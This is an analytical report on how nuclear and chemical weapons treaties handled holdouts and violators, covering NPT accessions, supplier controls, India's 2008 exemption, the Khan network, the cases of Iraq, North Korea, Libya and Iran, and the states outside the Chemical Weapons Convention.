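In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that American effort explains much of the treaty's growth. How much effort a country required depended on how closely it was tied to the American-led order. Close allies usually joined after ordinary diplomatic requests, while countries with weaker ties needed rewards or a personal appeal from the White House. The United States tried to coerce its adversaries and often failed, though Gibbons concludes that coercion was rare overall.

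Nicholas Miller, a contributor to Craig and colleagues, doubts this based on the book's own evidence. The United States and Canada implied to Japan that its nuclear supplies would be at risk if it did not ratify. American pressure was also central to Indonesia's decision, and Egypt and South Africa received threats. Gibbons largely accepted the objection. She replied that she might now distinguish public coercion, which the United States mostly kept for adversaries, from the private coercion it used on friends. A friendly government that seems to have joined willingly may therefore have done so after a private threat.

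It can be hard to establish that a threat worked, even against an adversary. Cuba announced in September 2002 that it would join the treaty, after refusing for more than thirty years. Gibbons attributes this to fear, since a senior American official had accused Cuba of having biological weapons four months earlier, and the United States was making similar accusations against Iraq, which it later invaded. Tom Sauer, another contributor, points out that Cuba was short of energy and had decided to explore nuclear power. Gibbons answers that governments almost never admit to giving in to an enemy, so the Cuban archives are unlikely to settle the question. Her evidence is therefore mostly timing, as is the evidence about why South Korea joined the ozone treaty.

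Gibbons found little evidence that the nuclear powers' promises to disarm led states to join the treaty. She still recommends that they disarm further, because she expects frustration among the other members to grow and American influence to decline.

The roundtable also exposes a weakness in Verdier's account, which assumes that the superpowers cared equally about non-proliferation throughout. Nixon cared little about it, and Gibbons thinks that Japan and Indonesia might have joined sooner if he had pushed them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help and set aside its concerns about Pakistan's nuclear programme. Verdier himself reports that Ronald Reagan's administration maintained full military aid to Pakistan until 1990. Pakistan may have been too expensive to recruit at any time, but the United States hardly tried to recruit it in the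 1980s.

### The joiners of the 1990s

Six important holdouts joined the treaty between 1991 and 1998. Their reasons differed, and only some had to give up nuclear weapons.

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered the country's six bombs destroyed, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, so the military threat was shrinking. The government was also preparing to end apartheid and wanted to end the country's isolation. Some observers suspect that it did not want to leave the bombs to a black-majority government. Each of these motives favoured disarmament, and the timing does not show which mattered most.

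Verdier describes American policy toward South Africa inconsistently. In one passage he gives American diplomacy an important role in the country's disarmament, and in another he lists South Africa among the states that received no incentives beyond what the treaty contained or implied. Whichever description is right, the change of leadership and the reduced threat made South Africa willing to disarm in return for less.

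France and China joined the treaty in 1992 as recognised nuclear-weapon states, so they kept their arsenals. France had already said in 1968 that it would behave as though it were a member. Their accession left fewer important suppliers outside the system, but it provides little evidence about how to persuade a holdout to disarm.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet nuclear warheads when it became independent in 1991, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. It joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state in December 1994 in return for side payments and security promises. The United States helped pay to dismantle the missiles, and Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian power stations. In the Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia undertook to respect Ukraine's borders, but none of them promised to fight for it. Michal Onderco, writing in Craig and colleagues,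 adds that the United States would have found Ukraine much harder to persuade without pressure from the European Union.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine could not easily have used the warheads in 1994 and would have lost Western support by keeping them, so refusing the deal might not have kept it safe. But any future holdout offered a similar promise will know what happened to Ukraine.

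Argentina and Brazil had each worried about the other's nuclear programme. Civilian governments replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the two countries began to open their nuclear sites to each other. In 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency and agreed to accept international safeguards on all their nuclear material. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Unlike South Korea, they were already following the substance of the treaty when they joined it.

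This sequence fits Verdier's idea that the main obstacle was the local rivalry, and Solingen's argument that domestic politics influences whether a country joins. Foreign guarantees and payments explain little of it. The inspections also let each government check what its neighbour was doing, which a promise from Washington could not have done.

### Supplier controls after India's 1974 test

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. In response, seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The group agreed on a list of sensitive items and conditions for exporting them.

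The NPT allowed members to sell nuclear equipment to a state outside the treaty if the buyer accepted safeguards on that equipment alone. The buyer could then run a safeguarded power station with foreign help and an uninspected weapons programme alongside it. The United States and the Soviet Union at first closed this gap on their own by demanding safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. They could do this because they controlled the supply of nuclear fuel until 1977.

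The NSG soon had its own holdout problem. The United States, Canada and Australia, which controlled much of the world's uranium, wanted strict rules, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium wanted to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. According to Verdier, the group did not meet for thirteen years and left its list unchanged, even as the technology advanced.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had built a large secret weapons programme with imported equipment. In response, the suppliers met again, and in 1992 they agreed to sell reactors, fuel and other listed items only to non-nuclear states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. A state outside the treaty could therefore no longer buy power stations abroad while keeping the rest of its programme closed to inspectors. The suppliers also extended controls to thousands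 of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses.

Verdier estimates that states joined the NPT at about half the normal rate between 1977 and 1991, when the suppliers were divided, and he credits the increase that followed to their renewed unity. But his test only compares that period with the years before and after it, so it cannot separate the effect of supplier unity from that of the Cold War's end, which came at the same time, along with the end of several conflicts that had kept countries out. Argentina and Brazil had also met the suppliers' new 1992 condition through their joint agreement before they joined the NPT, so that condition cannot explain why they joined.

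The controls made the nuclear programmes of India, Pakistan and Israel slower and more expensive, but did not make the three states join the treaty. India, which has little uranium of its own, ran its power reactors below capacity in the 2000s because it could not import enough fuel.

### The 2008 exemption for India

In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from the rule it had adopted in 1992. The United States had pressed for the exemption, partly because it wanted India as a partner against China's growing power. NSG members could now sell India nuclear fuel and technology for safeguarded civilian facilities, even though India kept other facilities for weapons.

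In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military programmes and place 14 of its 22 reactors, counting those under construction, under permanent safeguards. It also promised to accept more intrusive inspections at civilian sites, follow the NSG's export rules and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests.

Supporters saw India's exemption as a way to draw it partly into a system that it was never going to join. After 34 years of restrictions, India had more bombs and was no closer to signing the treaty. The exemption brought inspectors into more of its reactors and committed it to the suppliers' export rules. That commitment is valuable from a state that can export nuclear technology and might otherwise sell it to anyone.

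Critics replied that India had received the main practical benefit of NPT membership without its main obligation. Sauer, writing in Craig and colleagues, notes that non-proliferation experts thought the deal went against the spirit of the treaty, if not its letter. Imported uranium could also free India's own supplies for weapons. In Verdier's terms, the exemption reduced the penalty for staying out, so any other state with similar ambitions would have less reason to join.

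India accepted some of the rules surrounding the NPT but continued to make nuclear weapons, which the treaty exists to prevent. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties is stricter, since it covers only states that fully comply with the protocol's controls.

Events since 2008 partly support both sides. No NPT member had left by November 2026 to seek India's terms, and few could expect them, since India offered a huge market and strategic value to the United States. But Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. Since 2009 it has blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, citing the Indian deal among its reasons. China has opposed India's application to join the NSG, arguing that India is outside the NPT. The exemption improved relations between India and the suppliers but made Pakistan harder to win over.

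### The Khan network

An outsider's weapons programme can also supply other states. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He copied designs for gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium needed for a bomb, and took them to Pakistan. Khan then bought parts from firms in Europe and elsewhere, many in countries that had promised to control such exports.

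From the late 1980s, Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through many of the middlemen who had earlier supplied him. He also gave Libya a design for a nuclear weapon. His network used workshops and trading companies in several countries, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. How much the Pakistani government knew is still disputed.

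All three customers belonged to the NPT when the sales began. The network therefore let members in breach of the treaty get around other suppliers' limits by buying from an outsider. Inspectors could not visit Pakistan's enrichment plant to find the source, because Pakistan had never agreed to let them in.

Governments also had chances to stop Khan earlier. According to Sauer's account in Craig and colleagues, former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers said the CIA asked the Netherlands in the mid-1970s not to extradite Khan.

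Robichaud argues in Asterisk that export controls held up surprisingly well even against Khan's network. That view has some support, since Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without having built a bomb, and North Korea used plutonium, not Khan's centrifuges, to make its first one. But the network's sales shortened the work for Libya, North Korea and Iran, and the technology remained in the latter two after the network closed.

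### Whether the outsiders still matter

Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. India had 190 and Pakistan 170, according to SIPRI figures reported in National Herald's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, puts Israel's arsenal at 80 to 90 in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026). These three states, which never joined the treaty, together have about 450 warheads, or less than 4% of the total.

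These states still pose a risk despite that small share. India and Pakistan have fought each other since both became nuclear powers, most recently in May 2025. SIPRI reports that India now keeps 12 warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime. India used to store warheads and missiles separately, which gave its leaders more time to reconsider in a crisis.

The outsiders also affect what members are willing to do. Pakistan built its bomb because of India's, and Egypt cites Israel's arsenal as its reason for staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1995 the NPT's members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. To win Arab states' support, they also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and for Israel to accept safeguards on all its facilities. The Arab members gave up the power to let the treaty expire in exchange for a change that only Israel, which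 had not joined the treaty, could make. Thirty-one years later, Rauf observes, neither of the resolution's goals has been met.

This dispute has contributed to the treaty's recent problems. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, recall that the United States blocked agreement at the 2015 review conference over a proposed meeting on the Middle Eastern zone. In 2026 the main obstacle was a paragraph about Iran, a treaty member, according to both Flatoff and Kimball and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The disagreement over Iran also involved Israel, which was absent from the conference as a non-party. Israeli and American forces had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under safeguards, and Iran objected when the drafters removed criticism of the attacks.

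Outsiders do not always have this effect. In 2000, two years after the Indian and Pakistani tests, the members agreed on a final document in which the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The difference in 2015 and 2026 was that the members disagreed about an outsider. The United States was protecting Israel from demands that most of the Middle East's NPT members supported, so the members could not have applied joint pressure even if they had agreed on its aim.

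## Case history: members that broke or left the nuclear treaty

Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran worked in secret on technology for a bomb while they were non-nuclear members of the NPT. Because they were members, unlike India, Pakistan and Israel, other governments had a legal right to inspect them and a procedure for penalising them.

### From an inspector's report to sanctions

A non-nuclear member must declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors then measure the material, compare buildings with their declared designs and keep the sites under surveillance. Secret sites are harder to find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) says the agency depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services, which have spies and better satellites.

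*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* sets out what should happen when inspectors find a breach. They report it to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the board formally finds the state in non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

The board can impose only mild penalties. It can stop technical assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment, and suspend the state's rights as a member of the agency (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023). Only the Security Council can oblige every country to impose sanctions, or authorise force. Any of its five permanent members, the same five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, can veto such a decision.

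The board also has considerable discretion, because the agency's statute does not define non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

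### Leaving under Article X

Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. The notice period gives other governments time to negotiate or make threats, but it is short. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites research on 86 international agreements in which even a four-month notice period would rank in the shortest third.

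Withdrawal also ends the treaty's inspections, so a government could acquire reactors and expertise as a member, then leave and keep them. A state that leaves is still responsible for earlier breaches. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers to keep a contractual right to take back what they had sold, but nobody has explained how a supplier would recover a reactor from a government that refused to return it.

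### Iraq: a secret programme beside the inspected one

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and later bought a research reactor, known as Osirak, from France. Israel, fearing that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium, bombed it in June 1981, before it started operating. Iraq then began a large secret effort to enrich uranium, mainly with electromagnetic machines called calutrons. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex where inspectors checked the declared buildings about twice a year but had no routine power to inspect the buildings next door.

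After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make one bomb by April 1991, using enriched fuel that was under safeguards. The Gulf War stopped it, though bombing alone did not destroy the wider programme. The American target list contained two nuclear sites at the start of the war, but inspectors later identified more than twenty. The ceasefire terms gave inspectors the right to search anywhere and destroy what they found. Iraq resisted at first, and in June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors who had caught a convoy removing calutrons.

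Baker recounts that this near miss led governments to strengthen inspections. The main result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. In Verdier's model of the treaty, the protocol lowers q, the chance that a cheat escapes detection. In the earlier example, with a reward of 5 for joining, cutting q from one half to one quarter would reduce the penalty needed to deter cheating from 9 to about 4.3.

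Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards where the Additional Protocol applies. This is encouraging, but the protocol applies only to states that accept it, and states with activities to hide have the most reason to refuse.

Iraq's later history exposed a different weakness. Disarmament brought Saddam Hussein's government neither relief from sanctions nor safety, because Iraq could not persuade its enemies that it had disarmed. Inspectors had dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme by the mid-1990s, but sanctions continued, partly because of its other weapons programmes and its obstruction. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. By March 2003 they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded that month anyway, and its own search team concluded in 2004 that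 the programme had ended in 1991.

### North Korea: a freeze, then withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, in return for a Soviet promise of power reactors, but admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) only in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment. The inspectors' chemical tests indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite images pointed to two hidden waste sites that might show how much it had made. When the IAEA asked to inspect the sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions and the council only urged North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

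In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon, but it expected North Korea to respond with a war that would devastate Seoul, which lies within artillery range of the border. The two governments instead signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its reactor and its reprocessing plant under inspection. In exchange, an international consortium would build two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, and the United States would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was ready.

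The freeze on plutonium production lasted eight years. Two larger reactors that North Korea had been building in 1994 decayed and never operated, so the deal probably prevented a much bigger arsenal. But the promised power reactors fell far behind schedule, and North Korea secretly bought enrichment technology from the Khan network. When the United States confronted North Korea in October 2002, the deal collapsed. The oil deliveries stopped, and the country expelled the inspectors in December.

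On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, though the treaty's members have never formally ruled on it. No inspectors have returned as a result of the legal dispute.

North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006 and five more by September 2017. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the first test and by the end of 2017 had banned most of the country's main exports. China and Russia voted for those measures, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. SIPRI estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads in January 2025 and enough material for up to 40 more.

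### Libya: surrender for sanctions relief

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 and later became one of Khan's customers. It ordered parts for 10,000 advanced centrifuges, but much of the equipment was still in crates in 2003, and inspectors found no sign that Libya had produced enriched uranium with it.

British and American intelligence knew about some of the purchases. In March 2003 the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, approached Britain about giving up the country's illegal weapons. After nine months of secret talks, Libya announced in December that it would surrender the programme. American and British teams removed the most sensitive items within weeks. The IAEA's board found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004 but reported it to the Security Council only for information. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

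Several pressures favoured Libya's decision to give up its nuclear programme. Some American officials credited the invasion of Iraq, which began days after Gaddafi's approach, but Libya had been seeking an end to its isolation since at least 1999, when it held secret talks with the United States. Its oil industry also needed foreign equipment, and the interception of the centrifuge shipment in October 2003 made denial harder. Libya gave up little by trading the programme away, because the equipment was still in crates.

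### Iran from exposure to the 2015 deal

An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Inspectors then found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Iran voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, but stopped in February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council.

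The UN Security Council adopted six resolutions between 2006 and 2010 demanding that Iran suspend enrichment and cooperate with inspectors, and it imposed sanctions. Iran did not comply with most of the demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Meanwhile, it was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western governments exposed in 2009. American and European sanctions on its oil and banks did more economic damage from 2012, when its oil exports fell sharply.

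Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. A provision known as snapback kept Russia and China from using their Security Council vetoes to protect Iran. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

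The United States left the deal in 2018, arguing that it was too weak and did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran kept complying at first, as IAEA inspectors confirmed, but complied less as American sanctions tightened. In February 2021 Iran again stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

By June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). No other non-nuclear member of the NPT had ever produced uranium enriched to that level. At 60%, this stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. The agency considers roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 enough that it can no longer rule out a bomb, so the stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The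 agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, gave the same figure, as reported in The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, but added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

### Iran after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance. It based the finding on Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites (Al-Monitor, 2026). Israel attacked the next day, when inspectors had been due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

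Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile decided to use snapback, and the UN sanctions returned in September 2025. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. Iran had agreed that month on steps for resuming inspections but cancelled the agreement in November, after the board demanded fuller reports on its stockpile. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva. Despite a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, the two sides were still exchanging strikes in September, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

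The board took almost 15 months to send its 2025 finding to the Security Council. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany acknowledged that the statute required a report, but said the board had repeatedly delayed it to give Iran time to cooperate. The board approved the referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which had voted for sanctions in the 2000s, voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore calls new Council action unlikely.

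Nobody outside Iran can now confirm how much of the programme survives. In June 2026 the IAEA had recent access to only one site, the Bushehr power station, and could not state the size or location of the enriched uranium stockpile. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. On 13 November the agency again asked for access, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran's government says it can't give safe access to bombed sites and will accept verification only as part of a wider agreement. President Trump wrote on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal.

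On the same day, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for the country to consider leaving the NPT (Press TV, *Iran’s Assembly of Experts*, 2026). Iran was still a member in early December.

American policy towards Saudi Arabia may make a settlement with Iran harder. The United States wants Iran to accept the Additional Protocol but has negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not require it. *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (Arms Control Association, 2026) argues that this gives Iran, which refuses to be singled out, a reason to reject the protocol. Congress could still block the Saudi agreement in December.

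### What differed between the four cases

| State | Outside protector | Exposure to trade pressure | Distance from a bomb | Force against the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | None after it invaded Kuwait | High: sanctions stopped most oil exports | A few years at most | 1981 strike, 1991 war |
| North Korea, 2003 | China | Low, and increasingly limited to China | Probably months | Considered in 1994, never used |
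| Libya, 2003 | None | High: oil industry needed foreign equipment | Many years | None |
| Iran, 2025 | Russia and China, in diplomacy only | High, but China kept buying its oil | Weeks or less from bomb-grade uranium, longer from a weapon | 2025 and 2026 strikes |

A protector on the Security Council can weaken or prevent UN sanctions, but it may not be willing to fight for the state it protects. Russia and China opposed the measures against Iran without defending it from attack. North Korea had a defence treaty with China and could retaliate against Seoul on its own.

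A state's exposure to trade gave other governments influence over it only if they were prepared to lift sanctions if it complied, because a government that expects the same punishment whatever it does has little reason to comply. Libya received relief quickly. Iraq disarmed but remained under sanctions, and Iran lost most of its relief even though inspectors had confirmed that it was keeping to the deal.

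A state that got closer to a bomb could demand more in return for giving up its program, but it could also provoke an attack. Iran was particularly exposed in 2025 because it had enough enriched uranium to alarm its enemies but no weapon to deter them.

Military strikes have had mixed results. Israel's 1981 strike destroyed a reactor that Iraq might have used to make plutonium, but Iraq's secret programme grew afterwards, and inspectors could not see it. Israel also bombed a secret reactor in Syria in September 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Syria's programme depended on a single building above ground, whereas Iran had spread its work across many sites, some of them underground, and uranium is easier to move than a reactor. The strikes on Iran damaged its enrichment plants but also ended the inspections that had tracked its uranium stockpile. Another Iranian facility, at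 Pickaxe Mountain, is so deep that even one of the largest American conventional bombs would probably do it little harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026).

Four chosen cases are not enough to separate these causes. Libya lacked a protector, needed foreign trade and was far from a bomb, so any of the three might explain its surrender. The four became famous because the breach came to light, so they leave out any state that cheated without being caught, or that gave up the idea because it expected inspectors to find out. They also omit Romania, whose new government reported its communist predecessor's secret plutonium work in 1992 without any outside threat. How a case is judged depends on the date, since in 2016 Iran looked like a success for sanctions and negotiation.

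### Whether Libya's fate taught others to keep the bomb

In 2011 Libyans rebelled against Gaddafi, and NATO bombed his forces under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians. Rebels killed him in October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said in March that the disarmament deal was a trick to leave Libya open to invasion, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also contrasted Libya's surrender with Iran's defiance. On this view, a government that gives up its programme trades its protection for promises that later leaders may ignore.

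Libya may have had little protection to lose by disarming. Its programme was so far behind that it might not have produced a bomb by 2011, and a bomb would have been of little use against rebels in Libyan cities, though it might have deterred NATO. The dates give a better reason to doubt how much Libya's example influenced other states. North Korea left the NPT eight years before Gaddafi's death and tested its first device five years before it, so his fate can explain at most why it kept its weapons. Iran accepted the 2015 deal four years after his death, but it kept its enrichment plants, whereas Libya had given up its whole programme. The Libyan example may therefore have made governments unwilling to disarm completely without preventing them from accepting limits.

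Iran's experience now supports the argument more strongly than Libya's. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, the United States abandoned the deal while Iran was complying, and Israel and the United States later bombed Iran before it had a weapon. Nobody has bombed North Korea since it acquired nuclear weapons, but its threat to Seoul had already helped deter a US attack in 1994.

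## Case history: states outside the chemical weapons ban, and members in breach

The United States and Russia had declared more than nine-tenths of the world's known chemical agent, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) they agreed to destroy it. A government that joined therefore took on the same obligations as the strongest members, which was not true of the NPT. A government that stayed out lost some trade, though far less than under the ozone treaty.

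### What outsiders can still buy

Many chemicals that could be used in weapons are also used in ordinary products. The convention sorts the main ones into three lists, called schedules, and sets tighter limits on trade with non-parties for chemicals that civilian industry needs less.

| List | Civilian use | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Almost none, apart from small amounts for research, medicine and testing protective gear | None since 1997 |
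| Schedule 2 | Modest, for example in inks and flame retardants | Exports needed an end-use certificate until April 2000; no imports or exports since |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale, for example in pesticides and toiletries | Exports need an end-use certificate |

In an end-use certificate, the importing country's government names the final users and the quantities, and promises that the users will use the chemicals only for permitted purposes and will not pass them on. The convention required members to consider after five years whether Schedule 3 needed stricter rules, but they have never agreed on a ban. Chlorine is on none of the lists because industry uses so much of it.

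States outside the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) also face export controls. In 1985, after Iraq had attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons made from imported ingredients, exporting countries formed the Australia Group. According to NTI, an American research organisation, the group coordinates export controls and encourages its members to share intelligence. Members can refuse a sale to any country, including one that has joined the CWC, so joining does not guarantee access to chemicals. Iran and some other developing countries in the convention have long complained about this.

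Members accept inspections that states outside the convention avoid. OPCW inspectors visited about 240 civilian plants a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop one. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. A member that did so would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a similar demand in return.

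### The American chemical industry and the 1997 vote

The United States signed the convention in January 1993, but the Senate had still not approved it in October 1996, when Hungary's ratification gave the treaty enough parties to take effect. It would now do so on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. If it stayed out, the United States would have no vote in the new organisation and no inspectors on its staff, and American companies would face the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-parties.

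The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby, estimated that its members could lose $600 million a year in export sales, and it pressed senators to ratify. The sum was only about 1% of the roughly $60 billion in annual American chemical exports, and the estimate came from a group that wanted the treaty. Companies usually oppose new inspections, but the trade restrictions gave the large exporters a reason to accept them. Those firms had already helped negotiators design rules to protect their trade secrets.

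The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, and the United States ratified it the next day.

The United States had reasons besides export sales to ratify. A 1985 law had already committed it to destroying most of its chemical weapons, so it had little to lose militarily. Senior military figures supported ratification, and Bob Dole, the former Republican leader whose opposition had helped stop a vote in 1996, changed his mind just before the next vote. Ratification brought in the most important holdout, but the United States weakened the inspections it agreed to. One of the 28 conditions the Senate attached forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

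### Whether the trade rules moved anyone else

China ratified the convention on the same day as the United States, and Pakistan, Iran and Russia did so before the end of 1997. All four had chemical industries to protect, but they also had reasons to join an organisation that would inspect their rivals. The American decision could explain their timing at least as well as the trade rules, most of which had not yet taken effect.

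The Schedule 2 ban of April 2000 offers a clearer test, because governments knew the date in advance. Azerbaijan ratified on 29 February 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's table, and Kazakhstan, Colombia and Malaysia followed before the deadline. About as many states joined later that year, after the ban took effect, so the earlier ratifications may not have been a rush to avoid it.

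Membership grew faster a few years later, from just under 150 states at the end of 2002 to about 180 at the end of 2006. The trade rules had not changed, but in October 2003 the OPCW had adopted a plan to recruit the remaining outsiders, most of them small countries with little chemical trade. These governments seem to have responded more to attention and legal help than to the threat of losing imports.

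Taiwan had more to lose, since it has a large chemical industry, but it could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state. It declared in August 2002 that it fully complied with the convention. Unlike the ozone treaty, the CWC has no exemption for a non-party that proves it complies.

The United States is the only country where there is good evidence that the restrictions mattered, and they worked there through a powerful export industry that could lobby an elected legislature.

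### The four states still outside

Egypt has the most developed reason for refusing to join the CWC. It ratified the NPT in 1981, but Israel, whose undeclared nuclear weapons Egypt regards as the main danger in the region, took no matching step. When the CWC opened for signature in 1993, Egypt led an effort by Arab governments to stay out until Israel joined the NPT. It follows a similar policy on the Biological Weapons Convention, which it signed but never ratified. Egypt has never admitted to having chemical weapons, although there is strong evidence that its forces used them in Yemen in the 1960s.

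Arab states did not stay united in opposing the ban. Several signed immediately, and Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Sudan had all joined by 1999. Dawn's *N Korea, ME states say no to C-arms ban*, apparently from 2006, reported that Egypt, Israel, Lebanon and Syria were still citing the regional conflict. Rogelio Pfirter, then head of the OPCW, rejected this as an excuse because so many other countries in war zones had joined. Lebanon joined two years later. Egypt is now the only Arab state in the Middle East that has not joined.

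In the terms of Verdier's model, Egypt's penalty for staying out is a small loss of trade. It can't buy Schedule 2 chemicals from members, but many of them have substitutes, and it can get Schedule 3 chemicals with a certificate. Its main chemical exports are fertilisers, which aren't on any of the schedules. Joining would mean giving up its best remaining bargaining chip against Israel's nuclear weapons, and the members have offered it nothing comparable in return.

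Egypt's linkage has failed to change Israel's policy for more than thirty years. Continuing it can still be rational, since joining now would not bring an Israeli concession either. Egypt has put its effort into a yearly United Nations conference on a Middle East free of all weapons of mass destruction, but Israel does not attend.

Israel, which has signed but not ratified, neither confirms nor denies having chemical weapons. In the 1990s its leaders pointed to the arsenals of Syria and other neighbours, and worried that hostile members would use challenge inspections to get into its nuclear sites. Syria's accession in 2013 weakened the first objection but did not address the second. Israel remains in contact with the OPCW, whose *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025) records that six Israelis registered as observers at the members' conference in November 2024 and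 that Israel's ambassador spoke there.

North Korea is the non-member most likely to have a large stockpile. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated it at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes. In 2017 assassins used a nerve agent to kill the North Korean leader's half-brother at an airport in Malaysia, and the United States blamed the North Korean government. Trade restrictions under the CWC add almost nothing to the UN sanctions the country already faces. *Becoming the largest weapon control treaty*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, put the chance of North Korea joining soon at practically zero because the country had no diplomatic contact with the OPCW.

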